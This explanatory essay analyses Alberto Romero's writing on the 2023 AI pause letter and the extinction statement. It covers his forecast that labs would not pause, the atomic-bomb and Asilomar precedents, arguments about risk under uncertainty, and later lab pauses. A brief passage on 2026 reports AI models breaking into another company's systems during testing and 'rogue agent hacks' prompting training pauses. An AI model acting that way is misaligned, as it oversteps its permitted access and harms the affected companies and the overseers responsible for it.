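# Alberto Romero on the 2023 AI Pause Letter and the AI Extinction Statement

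## The two warnings and what Romero wrote about them

Alberto Romero is a Spanish writer who publishes *The Algorithmic Bridge*, a newsletter about artificial intelligence (AI). In the spring of 2023 he responded to two public warnings about the technology. The first, the pause letter, came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies. Its signatories asked AI companies to stop training their most advanced systems for at least six months. The second, the extinction statement, came two months later from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. It was one sentence long and concerned extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI wipes out humanity, intentionally or not. Romero shared the intention behind the pause letter but predicted that it would fail. He wondered whether the signatories of the extinction statement had acted out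 of responsibility or self-importance.

Romero introduces himself on the welcome page of The Algorithmic Bridge as "a writer who once tried to be an engineer". He takes no advertising, sponsorship or partnerships, and relies on paying subscribers. In an undated post, *TAB is almost a top 30 in the tech*, he counted almost 18,000 subscribers, more than 800 of them paying. In his launch post, he explained that his friends and family knew little or nothing about AI, and that he wanted to write for people like them. He also insisted that the people behind AI models bear all of the responsibility for the consequences. He writes as a commentator, and neither of his replies to the warnings reports research of his own, so their strength depends on their reasoning.

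Romero considered himself both a skeptic and an optimist about AI and saw no conflict between the two attitudes, though the two camps usually quarrel. In *The World Must Reconcile AI Skepticism and AI Optimism* he called himself "critical and skeptical" and saw "a non-trivial probability" that AI would do more harm than good if development continued in its current direction. A few lines later he called himself optimistic as well, and ranked AI, "done well", among the best quests humanity has ever embarked on.

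### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was the newest language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and had come out less than a month before. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and it had to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter did not specify how soon "quickly" was or which governments should act.

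The demand was narrower than the headlines about it. It covered only training, the stage at which a developer fits a new model to data before the public uses it, so a lab could obey the letter in full and still sell everything it had already built. The institute said in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* on 31 March 2023 that it did not want to ban AI research in general or products already on the market. The FAQ refers to models "larger" than GPT-4, whereas the letter refers to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4. An inspector could in principle measure a model's size, but the letter gives no way to measure power.

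The labs were not supposed to sit idle. Together with independent experts they were to use the time to write shared safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI, and outside experts were to audit and oversee them. The standard was high: any system that followed the protocols had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Research was to turn towards making existing systems more accurate, more transparent and easier to interpret. In parallel, developers were to help policymakers build up the regulation of AI much faster. The institute's minimum list for that work was long. It included:

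- new regulatory authorities devoted to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other means of telling synthetic material from real
- auditing and certification of AI systems
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

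Six months is very little time for a programme like that, although the signatories tied only the safety protocols to the pause itself.

Romero had reservations about the letter's premises. It opens by claiming that AI systems able to compete with human intelligence can pose profound risks to society, which the institute supported with research and the labs' own admissions. The letter says such technology needs careful planning, and that this was not happening even though the labs had spent recent months in "an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. It adds that the problem was not a distant one, because systems were already "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". It then asks whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, including the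 fulfilling ones, develop nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace them, or risk losing control of their civilisation. The signatories held that unelected technology executives should not make these decisions, and that powerful systems should be developed only once there was good reason to be confident that their effects would be positive and their risks manageable.

OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories agreed and added, "That point is now." They also argued that a society can stop a technology, and gave human cloning, modification of the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics as cases where it had.

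The institute's page dates the letter 22 March 2023, and Romero repeated that date, but the letter became public a week later. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems*, Bengio, who founded that Quebec research institute, signed the letter on 29 March. On the same day Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for many years, referred in TIME to a letter "published today".

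Bengio was among the best-known signatories. The forum post *FLI open letter* lists him beside the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the American politician Andrew Yang. It also lists two people from AI companies, Connor Leahy of Conjecture and Emad Mostaque of Stability. Kahn (2023) gave the first day's count in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and two days later Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* put the total above 1,800. A year later, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, put it at more than 30,000, and the counter on the institute's page now shows 31,810.

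That last figure deserves less weight than the famous names because anyone could sign through a form on the website. A commenter under the forum post complained that the letter had too little protection against people submitting false names, though the institute provided an address for reporting signatures added in error.

### The extinction statement

The second warning appeared on 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives its full text: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

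The extinction statement made news because of who signed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of three leading labs, all signed. So did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists and both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Other signatories included Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook together, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the scientists behind every version of GPT up to then. Professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed, as did AI professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. The center pointed out that Meta's leaders did not sign. The press release gives no total. The center confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, which is a stricter check than a web form.

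The two documents differ most in what a signatory endorsed. A lab director who signed the pause letter was calling for an immediate halt to work at their own lab, with a stated length and threshold. The extinction statement names a priority but contains no deadline and no instruction to a company or a government, so a signatory could go on training larger models without contradicting it. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, went further in the press release, calling for guardrails, new institutions and cooperation on the scale of the effort against nuclear war, but the signatories had put their names only to the sentence. Its lack of specific demands probably helps to explain why heads of rival labs signed it alongside academics who, like Bengio and Russell, had also signed the letter.

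### What Romero wrote

The first of Romero's three relevant texts is the essay *Why the FLI Open Letter Won't Work*, which directly addresses the pause letter. Its exact publication date is uncertain, but it cannot be earlier than 29 March 2023, because it links to Yudkowsky's article in TIME. Romero also writes as if the argument over the letter were still fresh.

The second, *The Missing Piece in Geoffrey Hinton's Newfound Fear of AI Existential Risk*, followed on 5 May 2023, between the two warnings. Hinton had just resigned from Google so that he could speak about the dangers of AI, and Romero thought most journalists and readers had misread what Hinton feared. The essay doesn't respond to either warning, but it belongs with the other two because it contains Romero's definition of existential risk, or "x-risk", and shows how much he thought anyone could know about the subject. He uses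 the term to mean extinction risk, though strictly it also covers disasters that humanity survives but never recovers from. Hinton signed the extinction statement less than four weeks after the essay appeared.

The third text is an item in *What You May Have Missed #30*, an issue of Romero's regular news column. *What You May Have Missed #1* describes the column as a fortnightly selection of links with an overview and some more subjective comment, but by 2023 it was weekly. Number 26 came out on 8 May and number 34 on 3 July, so number 30 should date from about 5 June, six days after the extinction statement. Romero reserves the rest of this issue and of the Hinton essay for paying subscribers, so this discussion covers only the open parts.

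Most of the item in number 30 quotes other people. Romero reproduces the sentence, names five signatories and adds the center's note stressing that AI poses other urgent risks, among them misinformation, bias, job losses and autonomous weapons. He then quotes a dozen reactions, which he describes as "mostly contrarian takes" worth listening to. He explains the imbalance by saying that the arguments for signing are "pretty clear". Quoting a reaction does not mean he agrees with it. He gives his own view only in a short paragraph at the end, which discusses whether AI researchers can compare themselves with the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb, and what moved the researchers to sign.

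Romero stated his view of the pause letter at once. "I agree with the letter's intention", he wrote in the essay, "but not completely with the premises", by which he meant the reasons behind the letter. He did not say which premises he doubted, and his list of further reading does not settle the question. He calls the critical responses of Emily M. Bender, Matthew Barnett, Arvind Narayanan and Timnit Gebru reasonable. Bender and Gebru were critical even though the institute had cited a paper of theirs in support of its first claim. Romero also recommends a response from the opposite side by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and mentions Yudkowsky, who had declined to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. His warmest recommendation is for Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the letter without agreeing with all of it. Some weeks later,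 Romero returned to the dispute in *What You May Have Missed #24*, under the heading "Essays against the (premises of the) FLI open letter", which shows that the criticism interested him but not that he agreed with it.

Romero also described his essay as "a lateral view" that gave his reasons for believing the letter would not work, then or later. He warned that it was not a defence of his own stance or a review of the arguments for and against the letter. A person can consistently believe that a pause would be good and that it will never happen. Romero argued at length that it would not happen. He sympathised with the idea that a pause would be good but did not work out a case for it, and he came closest to endorsing the demand when he remarked that the people sounding the alarm may be right that it is time "to pause and reflect".

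Readers pressed him on this in the comments. One wrote that people are slow to believe in a danger for good reason, since a first accident separates a real risk from an invented one. A reply that is evidently Romero's agreed and added, "I'm really not taking any stance here, just stating an observation about human nature." This is hard to reconcile with the essay, where he begins by agreeing with the letter's intention and later calls the refusal to act on known risks a poor argument. It does fit the essay's main point, a forecast about how people behave. In another reply, also evidently his, he conceded that his analysis was "superficial" and that one could write many books on the matter without reaching a conclusion.

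## Why Romero expected no pause

Romero based his forecast on a general view of how people deal with danger. In The Algorithmic Bridge he makes his points loosely and with many asides, but in order they run like this:

1. People are bad at predicting the future, and even worse at acting on their predictions when that means giving something up.
2. They learn after the fact, so a danger has to hurt them once before they change course.
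3. The lesson does not carry over when the next danger comes from a different technology.
4. The people with the most power are also the most overconfident, and in AI they have money as a motive.
5. Warnings will therefore not stop the labs, however many experts sign them. "We're going to do it anyway."

Romero compared a new danger to a stone in the road, which people may not trip over twice but will trip over once. He thought OpenAI, Google and Microsoft accepted that the risks were real but kept going because nothing terrible had happened yet. He called this attitude risk denialism and expected it to prevail, even though it was a poor argument.

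One of the people Romero criticizes is the writer Daniel Jeffries, who had argued that people can make a technology safer only by releasing it and learning from its use. Romero understates their agreement, since both think that people learn mainly from experience. But Jeffries assumes that the first failures will be mild enough to learn from. Romero asks the reader to imagine applying the same advice to nuclear weapons.

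Romero also considers a question from a regular reader, Phil Tanny, who asks whether any reasonable benefit could justify one more risk to the survival of the species. Romero answers no, because every benefit anyone might name is speculative. That is too quick, since the danger is also speculative and he takes it seriously. But his forecast depends only on the labs not waiting for an answer, so it could be right even if his own answer is wrong.

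Romero offers little support for the claim that lessons do not carry over. He suggests, without elaborating, that humility fades or that people are "just forgetful". Apart from a passing mention of climate change, all his historical evidence comes from one case.

### The atomic bomb

According to Romero, physicists knew that nuclear weapons were dangerous before, during and after their development, and most opposed the Manhattan Project. The United States still dropped two bombs on Japan. People learned that it might have been better not to build the bombs only after tens of thousands had died, and by then they could only limit the weapon's spread and rely on shared fear.

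The claim about most physicists is wrong. Physicists themselves had pressed for the work. Leo Szilard helped write the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. Thousands of scientists and engineers later joined the Manhattan Project. Historians usually count Joseph Rotblat, who left in late 1944, as the only scientist who quit for reasons of conscience.

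Organised opposition came late, mostly from the project's laboratory in Chicago, and was about the bomb's use. In June 1945 a committee of seven under James Franck warned of an arms race and urged the government to demonstrate the weapon on uninhabited ground first. In July Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use it against Japan unless he had made the surrender terms public and Japan had refused them. That month the laboratory polled 150 of its scientists. The most popular option, with 46 per cent, was a limited military demonstration in Japan before full use, while only 2 per cent wanted to keep the weapon out of the war altogether.

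Romero's argument would have worked nearly as well with the weaker claim that some of the people who understood the bomb best warned against using it and failed. Even then, arrogance is only part of the reason they failed. The petition got stuck on its way through the military and didn't reach Truman before the bombing. A scientific panel that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, did consider a demonstration but advised, perhaps mistakenly, that none was likely to end the war.

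The campaigners for a pause cited the same history. Akhil (2023), in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* of 31 March, presented the Franck Report and the Szilard petition as relevant to the present day. They are awkward precedents for a campaign, since neither prevented the atomic bombing of Japan.

Romero also cites the farewell speech that Oppenheimer gave to his fellow scientists three months after the bombings. Romero relies on a one-sentence summary by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, according to which Oppenheimer justified the pursuit of the bomb as inevitable and stressed that scientists must expand human understanding and control of nature. The summary is accurate but incomplete. Oppenheimer did call the work "an organic necessity", but he also named more ordinary motives, including fear that the enemy would build the bomb first, curiosity and a sense of adventure. He spent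 much of the speech on the need for international control.

Oppenheimer's speech is good evidence that clever people can pursue something they know is dangerous, but poor evidence that harm teaches them not to. He was speaking after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he still defended having built the bomb. Governments went on to build tens of thousands more. At most, they learned from 1945 not to use the weapon in war, which is a much weaker lesson than the one Romero draws.

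### Technologies that people held back

One failed warning does not prove that warnings always fail, and the Future of Life Institute had cited four cases of restraint. Two of them fit Romero's view well, because the restraint came after something had gone wrong. Eugenics lost its respectability largely after decades of forced sterilisation and the crimes of Nazi Germany. The American government stopped funding some gain-of-function experiments in October 2014, a few months after safety lapses with dangerous germs at federal laboratories, though nobody had died.

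Human cloning and changes to the germline, the DNA that children inherit, are harder for Romero to explain. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many governments moved to prohibit human cloning before anyone had cloned a person. A European convention from the same year prohibits inheritable changes to the human genome. Restraint on germline editing has not been perfect, since the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and no rush of imitators followed.

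The institute left the clearest counterexample off its list. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material combined from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. The pause had lasted about seven months, close to what the pause letter asked for. No accident had prompted it, so it is not a law of human nature that people learn only from harm.

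It might still be true of AI, because the biologists had advantages that the AI labs lack. Most of them depended on public money, so a funding agency could enforce the rules. Very little commercial money was at stake, since Genentech, the first company to build a business on the technique, dates from 1976. They also had a specific hazard in mind and a remedy to work on while they waited. Human cloning, meanwhile, revolted most people and promised little profit.

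AI did have one advantage of its own, because its hardware is easy to track. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, made that point in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), an interview six months after the letter. He said that few companies make the necessary chips and that the data centres are large enough to detect from space. But AI was nothing like molecular biology in 1974 when it came to money. The financial motive, which Romero mentions almost in passing, therefore supports his forecast better than the general claims about human nature do.

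### The China objection

Several of Romero's readers argued for continuing AI development without denying the risks. One commenter on The Algorithmic Bridge argued that the country with the best AI will gain a huge economic and military advantage, and that Russia and China were surely going as fast as they could. The same reader asked what would have happened if the Americans had held back from building the bomb out of caution while Germany went ahead. Another reader, who also brought up Hitler, argued that stopping may make a bad outcome more likely unless everyone agrees to stop.

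Someone replied that China had no prospect of gaining an edge over the West in six months. The writer was evidently Romero, since he added that he had almost included a section on the matter. The reply addresses the letter's minimum demand but not the worry behind the objection, because the signatories asked for *at least* six months and a government could extend a moratorium. The parallel with Germany is weaker than it looks, because the Americans finished their bomb even though Allied investigators had found by the end of 1944 that the Germans were nowhere near one.

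Tegmark went further than Romero and told Albergotti that the China problem was "overhyped" and that lobbyists use it to derail regulation. He pointed out that China had cracked down harder on its technology companies than America had, and argued that the Communist Party has its own reasons to fear that a Chinese firm might build something that could overthrow it.

Romero's answer was reasonable in 2023, but by 2026 it no longer worked. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* described Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and modify, as having reached frontier-level performance. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced a passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By that estimate, a six-month pause by American labs alone would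 use up half or all of their lead.

That does not necessarily justify racing. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States does not have a lead that long. Lifland concludes that it should pause AI research as soon as possible to convince China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown, and resume only if that fails.

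### What the labs did

The forecast was accurate at first. Two days after the letter became public, Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* that Sundar Pichai was not ready to pause. No leading lab paused that year. In March 2024 Aguirre, writing for the institute that had published the letter, said that the companies had if anything sped up, and described even the careful ones as experimenting until the danger becomes manifest and "only then considering a pause". That is almost exactly Romero's second premise, but Aguirre drew a different conclusion from it, that lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside.

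The forecast was also an easy one. Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said his main goal was to make people feel safe raising the question without looking like Luddites, and on that count he was "overwhelmed by the success of the letter". His claim should be discounted a little, since he made it when the failure was already plain. But the US Senate did hold hearings after the letter, and Aguirre could list a US executive order, a declaration by 28 countries and the European Union's AI Act. Tegmark also complained about people who call the outcome inevitable, because people who believe they have lost stop resisting. He didn't mention Romero, but Romero's "we're going to do it anyway" is the sort of statement he meant.

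In October 2025 the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text of the statement. (The institute's website now dates the announcement March 2026.) The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. In an accompanying poll, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should build superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe, but the labs kept working towards it.

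Romero could be right that there would be no pause and still be wrong about the reason, because at least two other explanations fit the events of 2023 as well as his does.

One explanation is competition. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard name for this situation, in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each does better by pressing on whatever the others do. People in that position can fully understand a danger and still not stop. Experiencing a disaster wouldn't change that, but an enforceable agreement might. Romero would probably have disagreed with this explanation. Four months after the letter, he argued in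 *There's No AI Race* (2023) that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had always been on the same team, and called their contest a "masquerade". If he was right, they had less excuse for not stopping together, and money better explains why they didn't.

Amodei gave the other explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one might behave. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. As the head of a lab that didn't pause, he has an interest in this explanation. Still, his condition for a pause, that researchers have a use for the time, is one the biologists of 1974 met.

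The events of 2026 help tell these explanations apart. That summer, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during an internal test, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. Sam Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. The pauses fit Romero's point about learning after the fact well. But he had expected the labs to carry on until a stone "makes us all fall over", and thought it might take something like Hiroshima to convince the most stubborn. Instead, the labs paused briefly even though, by Amodei's account, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

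Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first long stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that neither an incident nor any credible concern about one had prompted the delay. If that account is complete, a lab gave something up because of a prediction, which people hardly ever do according to Romero's first two premises.

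That is probably only part of the explanation. Two months earlier, Amodei had given two reasons for slowing down. He said that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that progress might outrun anyone's ability to control it. He also cited OpenAI's incident, which he urged every lab to treat as its own. So harm, or something close to it, had already helped to change his mind, even if no new incident determined the date. The delay is weak evidence against the claim that people learn *only* from disaster.

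Amodei called Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland looked at how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, and the group's model gave a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. This delay is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic postponed one training run and did not stop its research. Romero's premise about sacrifice concerns how much the company gave up, but the aim of the pause letter depends on the delay to dangerous capabilities, which by this estimate was very small. Anthropic also has a trial rule that it must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next ones. In the group's model, keeping to this rule throughout the period of fastest progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two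 weeks.

None of this amounts to the pause that Romero said would never come, "not now nor in the future". The signatories had asked every key actor to pause for six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), which announced the delay, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know that the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway.

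## How real Romero took the danger to be

Romero didn't need to decide how dangerous AI is to predict that nobody would pause, since people ignore false alarms as well as true ones. But he could hardly accuse the labs of denialism without taking a position on the danger, because denialism means refusing to accept something real. He wrote about the danger three times in the spring of 2023, and his answers are hard to reconcile.

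### Risk and harm

In his essay on the pause letter, Romero imagines the people who build large models reasoning that existential risks are still imaginary and that science fiction is no reason to halt progress. He replies in The Algorithmic Bridge that a risk "isn't yet a harm because it hasn't happened". That is what the word means, so the lack of a disaster so far is no reason to skip precautions.

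This answers a bad reason for calm but doesn't justify alarm, since imaginary dangers haven't happened either. Romero writes that a risk implies "an arbitrarily large possibility" of harm, but a risk can also be tiny. He also speaks of "known risks" shortly after admitting that nobody knows which way powerful AI will go. The term fits only the harm that existing AI was already doing, which researchers such as Bender and Gebru had pointed out. He mentions this harm in passing because he doubted that his opponents would count it.

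Romero called Jeffries's advice to learn from real-world use "Good on paper. Terrible in hindsight." The advice plainly fails for nuclear weapons, because using the weapon is the harm. That example shows that the advice has exceptions, but not that AI is one of them. A company can correct a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, and user complaints will probably reveal errors that the company's tests missed. Jeffries's advice fails for mistakes that nobody can undo, and Romero doesn't show that AI can cause one.

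Romero didn't want to frighten people. He thought doomsaying and fearmongering were bad for people's beliefs and for science, and were bad arguments. But he thought it unwise to dismiss a view as fearmongering when the people who held it had spent much of their careers on the subject. Years spent on a subject are a weak credential, though, and Romero didn't consistently rely on them. In the Hinton essay a few weeks later, he gave Hinton's warning more weight than Yudkowsky's, even though Yudkowsky had been warning for far longer and Hinton had never voiced such fears in public before. By then Romero cared more about expertise in AI, which he thought Yudkowsky lacked.

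Romero didn't share the darkest view. If Yudkowsky, Musk and the late physicist Stephen Hawking were right, he wrote, humanity might not get a second chance, but "I might not think this will happen". He gave no probability and added that his belief didn't matter, since everyone would probably find out. His image of the stone in the road depends on people getting up again after they fall, so it fits every AI disaster except human extinction, the one in the statement.

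### The upside argument

Romero's most direct argument against running the risk is his answer to Tanny, that no benefit can justify another threat to human survival as long as every benefit is speculative. But extinction is speculative too, so if that is enough to rule out the benefits, it also rules out the danger. Romero needs a reason to treat the two differently, and he doesn't give one. The best candidate is that extinction is permanent, while people who put off a useful technology can still build it later. Some people may die because of a delay, if AI would have cured them, but humanity would survive.

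Permanence makes a small probability matter more, but someone still has to show that the probability is worth worrying about. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares failed to do this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Romero had called Barnett one of the reasonable critics of the pause letter. The three aren't neutral, since their critics tell them their work will destroy the world. Still, their complaint applies to the upside argument, which contains no evidence of danger. Read strictly, Tanny's test would also block any technology with the slightest chance of ending humanity unless its inventors could prove the benefits beforehand, which they rarely can.

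Romero was more generous about the benefits in his Algorithmic Bridge reply to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's long essay on how AI could improve the world. He accepted for the sake of argument that people would solve the risks and that powerful AI would arrive, and on those assumptions he agreed with most of Amodei's predictions, including cures for most diseases and growth beyond that of the Industrial Revolution. But Amodei had not described how to get there, and Romero thought nobody could. This is a better argument than the one he took from Tanny. The benefits come only if people deal with the danger first, so anyone who cites them as a reason to go ahead has to say how likely people are to do that. Even if they did, Romero feared a loss other than extinction, that people might become "mere cosmic luggage", spectators of a progress they could no longer follow.

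### What the experts know

In the Hinton essay, Romero complained that most people judged Hinton's fear by its strength and by how many experts shared it, and overlooked how confident Hinton was that it would come true. According to Romero, Hinton was worried "because he doesn't know", and nobody else knew either, since even present-day AI was largely a mystery.

The point is useful, because "might" can easily become "will" in a headline. But low confidence doesn't mean low probability. A doctor who can't tell whether a lump is cancer orders a biopsy rather than taking the uncertainty as good news. Romero's three measures also depend on one another. If all the experts are guessing, agreement among many of them means much less.

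A month later, Romero questioned Hendrycks's comparison of the extinction statement's signatories to the atomic scientists who warned about their own invention. "Can we really compare AGI with atomic bombs?" he asked in The Algorithmic Bridge. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Romero wrote that the physicists had reached their conclusion from theories developed over centuries, and he asked what AI researchers knew about AGI or its dangers.

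Romero exaggerates the physicists' head start, since scientists discovered nuclear fission only in late 1938. But before the first test, the physicists were able to calculate whether a bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, and they concluded that it would not. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate the chance that a planned system will end in catastrophe.

The physicists also made large mistakes despite their theory. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls Castle Bravo, the 1954 American hydrogen bomb test whose designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The excess alone was about 600 times the Hiroshima explosion, and the fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Still, the designers never doubted that they had built a bomb, whereas experts disagree about whether AGI poses a danger at all.

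Two reactions Romero quoted show how wide the disagreement was. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said there was no credible blueprint for anything close to human-level AI. François Chollet, then at Google, said that no existing model or technique could pose an extinction risk, "not even in nascent form", and that this would hold for the foreseeable future. That is a confident forecast about a technology nobody understood, so Romero's question is as hard for Chollet to answer as it is for the signatories.

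Researchers may not need to know much about AGI to have grounds for concern. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence would give people, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks many people have mistakenly dismissed the whole risk because they find a rogue machine implausible. If he is right, nobody has to predict an AGI's goals to be concerned, though the argument still assumes that someone can build one. Ian Goodfellow, a machine learning security researcher whom Romero also quoted, reported the more immediate problem that the abilities and use of machine learning systems were growing much faster than their reliability.

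### Two uses of the bomb

In the spring essay, Romero used the bomb to prove that people ignore dangers they know about: "They saw it coming but did it anyway." In June he doubted that AI researchers could see what was coming. He can hold both views as long as the first is only about behaviour, because people can ignore badly founded warnings as well as good ones. He had also written in the spring that AI and nuclear weapons don't carry exactly the same kind of risk. His June doubt therefore doesn't undermine his forecast, but it weakens his charge of risk denialism, because a lab director who answers a warning with "you don't know that" is making the same point Romero made in June.

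Romero also drew different conclusions from people's ignorance about AI. In the spring essay, he wrote that nobody knew where AI was heading and treated that as a reason to hear the pessimists out. In May he presented ignorance as the source of Hinton's worry. In June he held it against the signatories, including Hinton. He only asked a question, though, so he may have been probing the comparison without rejecting it. The three positions are consistent if ignorance justifies worry but not certainty. But then he has little to object to in the extinction statement, whose signatories claimed only that there was a risk.

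### Whether ignorance is a reason for calm

The philosopher Huw Price makes the best case for worrying about a danger without knowing how real it is, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency room doctors keep many healthy people under observation to avoid missing a heart attack, and courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both places, the worse mistake determines who carries the burden of proof. With extinction, the worse mistake is to dismiss a real danger, so the burden falls on anyone who wants to ignore it.

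Price, a former director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, illustrates this with the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers warned that its seals could fail in the cold, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit. Even a one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people means 800 expected deaths. By that standard, Chollet has to be almost perfectly sure that disaster isn't coming, even if Hinton doesn't know that it is.

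Price admits that the parallel is imperfect, because the Challenger engineers had designed the part that worried them and nobody has designed an AGI. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten raised a more basic objection, suggesting that alien warships might be on their way to demolish the Earth and that rapidly developed AI might be the only hope of survival. The commenter said there was no evidence for or against this and asked, "Are you willing to take that chance?" If a bare possibility is enough to justify action, it can justify speeding up AI development as easily as slowing it down.

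Price can answer with his rule that people should listen to experts, since leading AI scientists are worried about AI and no astronomers are worried about the warships. But then the argument depends on the experts' judgement, which Romero had questioned.

Attention to one danger also leaves less for others. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes longtermism as a view on which the probability of extinction outweighs present improvements such as building a hospital. Deb Raji, an AI researcher whom Romero quoted, asked why something should need to be an "existential risk" to matter. Price accepts that time and money are limited but wants the same community to work on immediate and distant risks together. His principle also covers only when to take a danger seriously, not what to do about it. That makes it a better defence of the extinction statement, which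 was a call for priority, than of a six-month pause.

The Future of Life Institute did demand proof of safety, proposing a ban on superintelligence that would last at least until scientists agreed that the work was safe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Hinton among the supporters. Under such a ban, uncertainty would be enough to stop development, whereas Amodei puts more weight on finding out whether the danger is real. In a passage quoted by the legal publication Lawfare, he wanted the search for evidence to be honest enough to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger" as well.

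### Romero's later views

By the summer of 2025, Romero doubted that AGI was near. In *I'm Losing All Trust in the AI Industry* (2025), he argued that top researchers would not keep changing employers if they believed world-changing AI was at most five years away, and concluded that no lab was close. The inference is shaky, because a researcher might move to join the lab that looks most likely to get there first. In *85 Things I've Learned About AI* (2025), he followed Narayanan in advising readers to treat AI as a "normal" technology, not as a sign of coming apocalypse or utopia.

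He wavered over how to take the labs' own statements. In *On the Psychology of AI People* (October 2025), he called it "deeply unserious" to explain them mainly as marketing. In *19 Anti-Populist Takes on AI* (December 2025), he called existential risk "a valid philosophical concern" but advised readers to assume marketing when executives talk about it. He admitted this was unfair to researchers who speak up in good faith.

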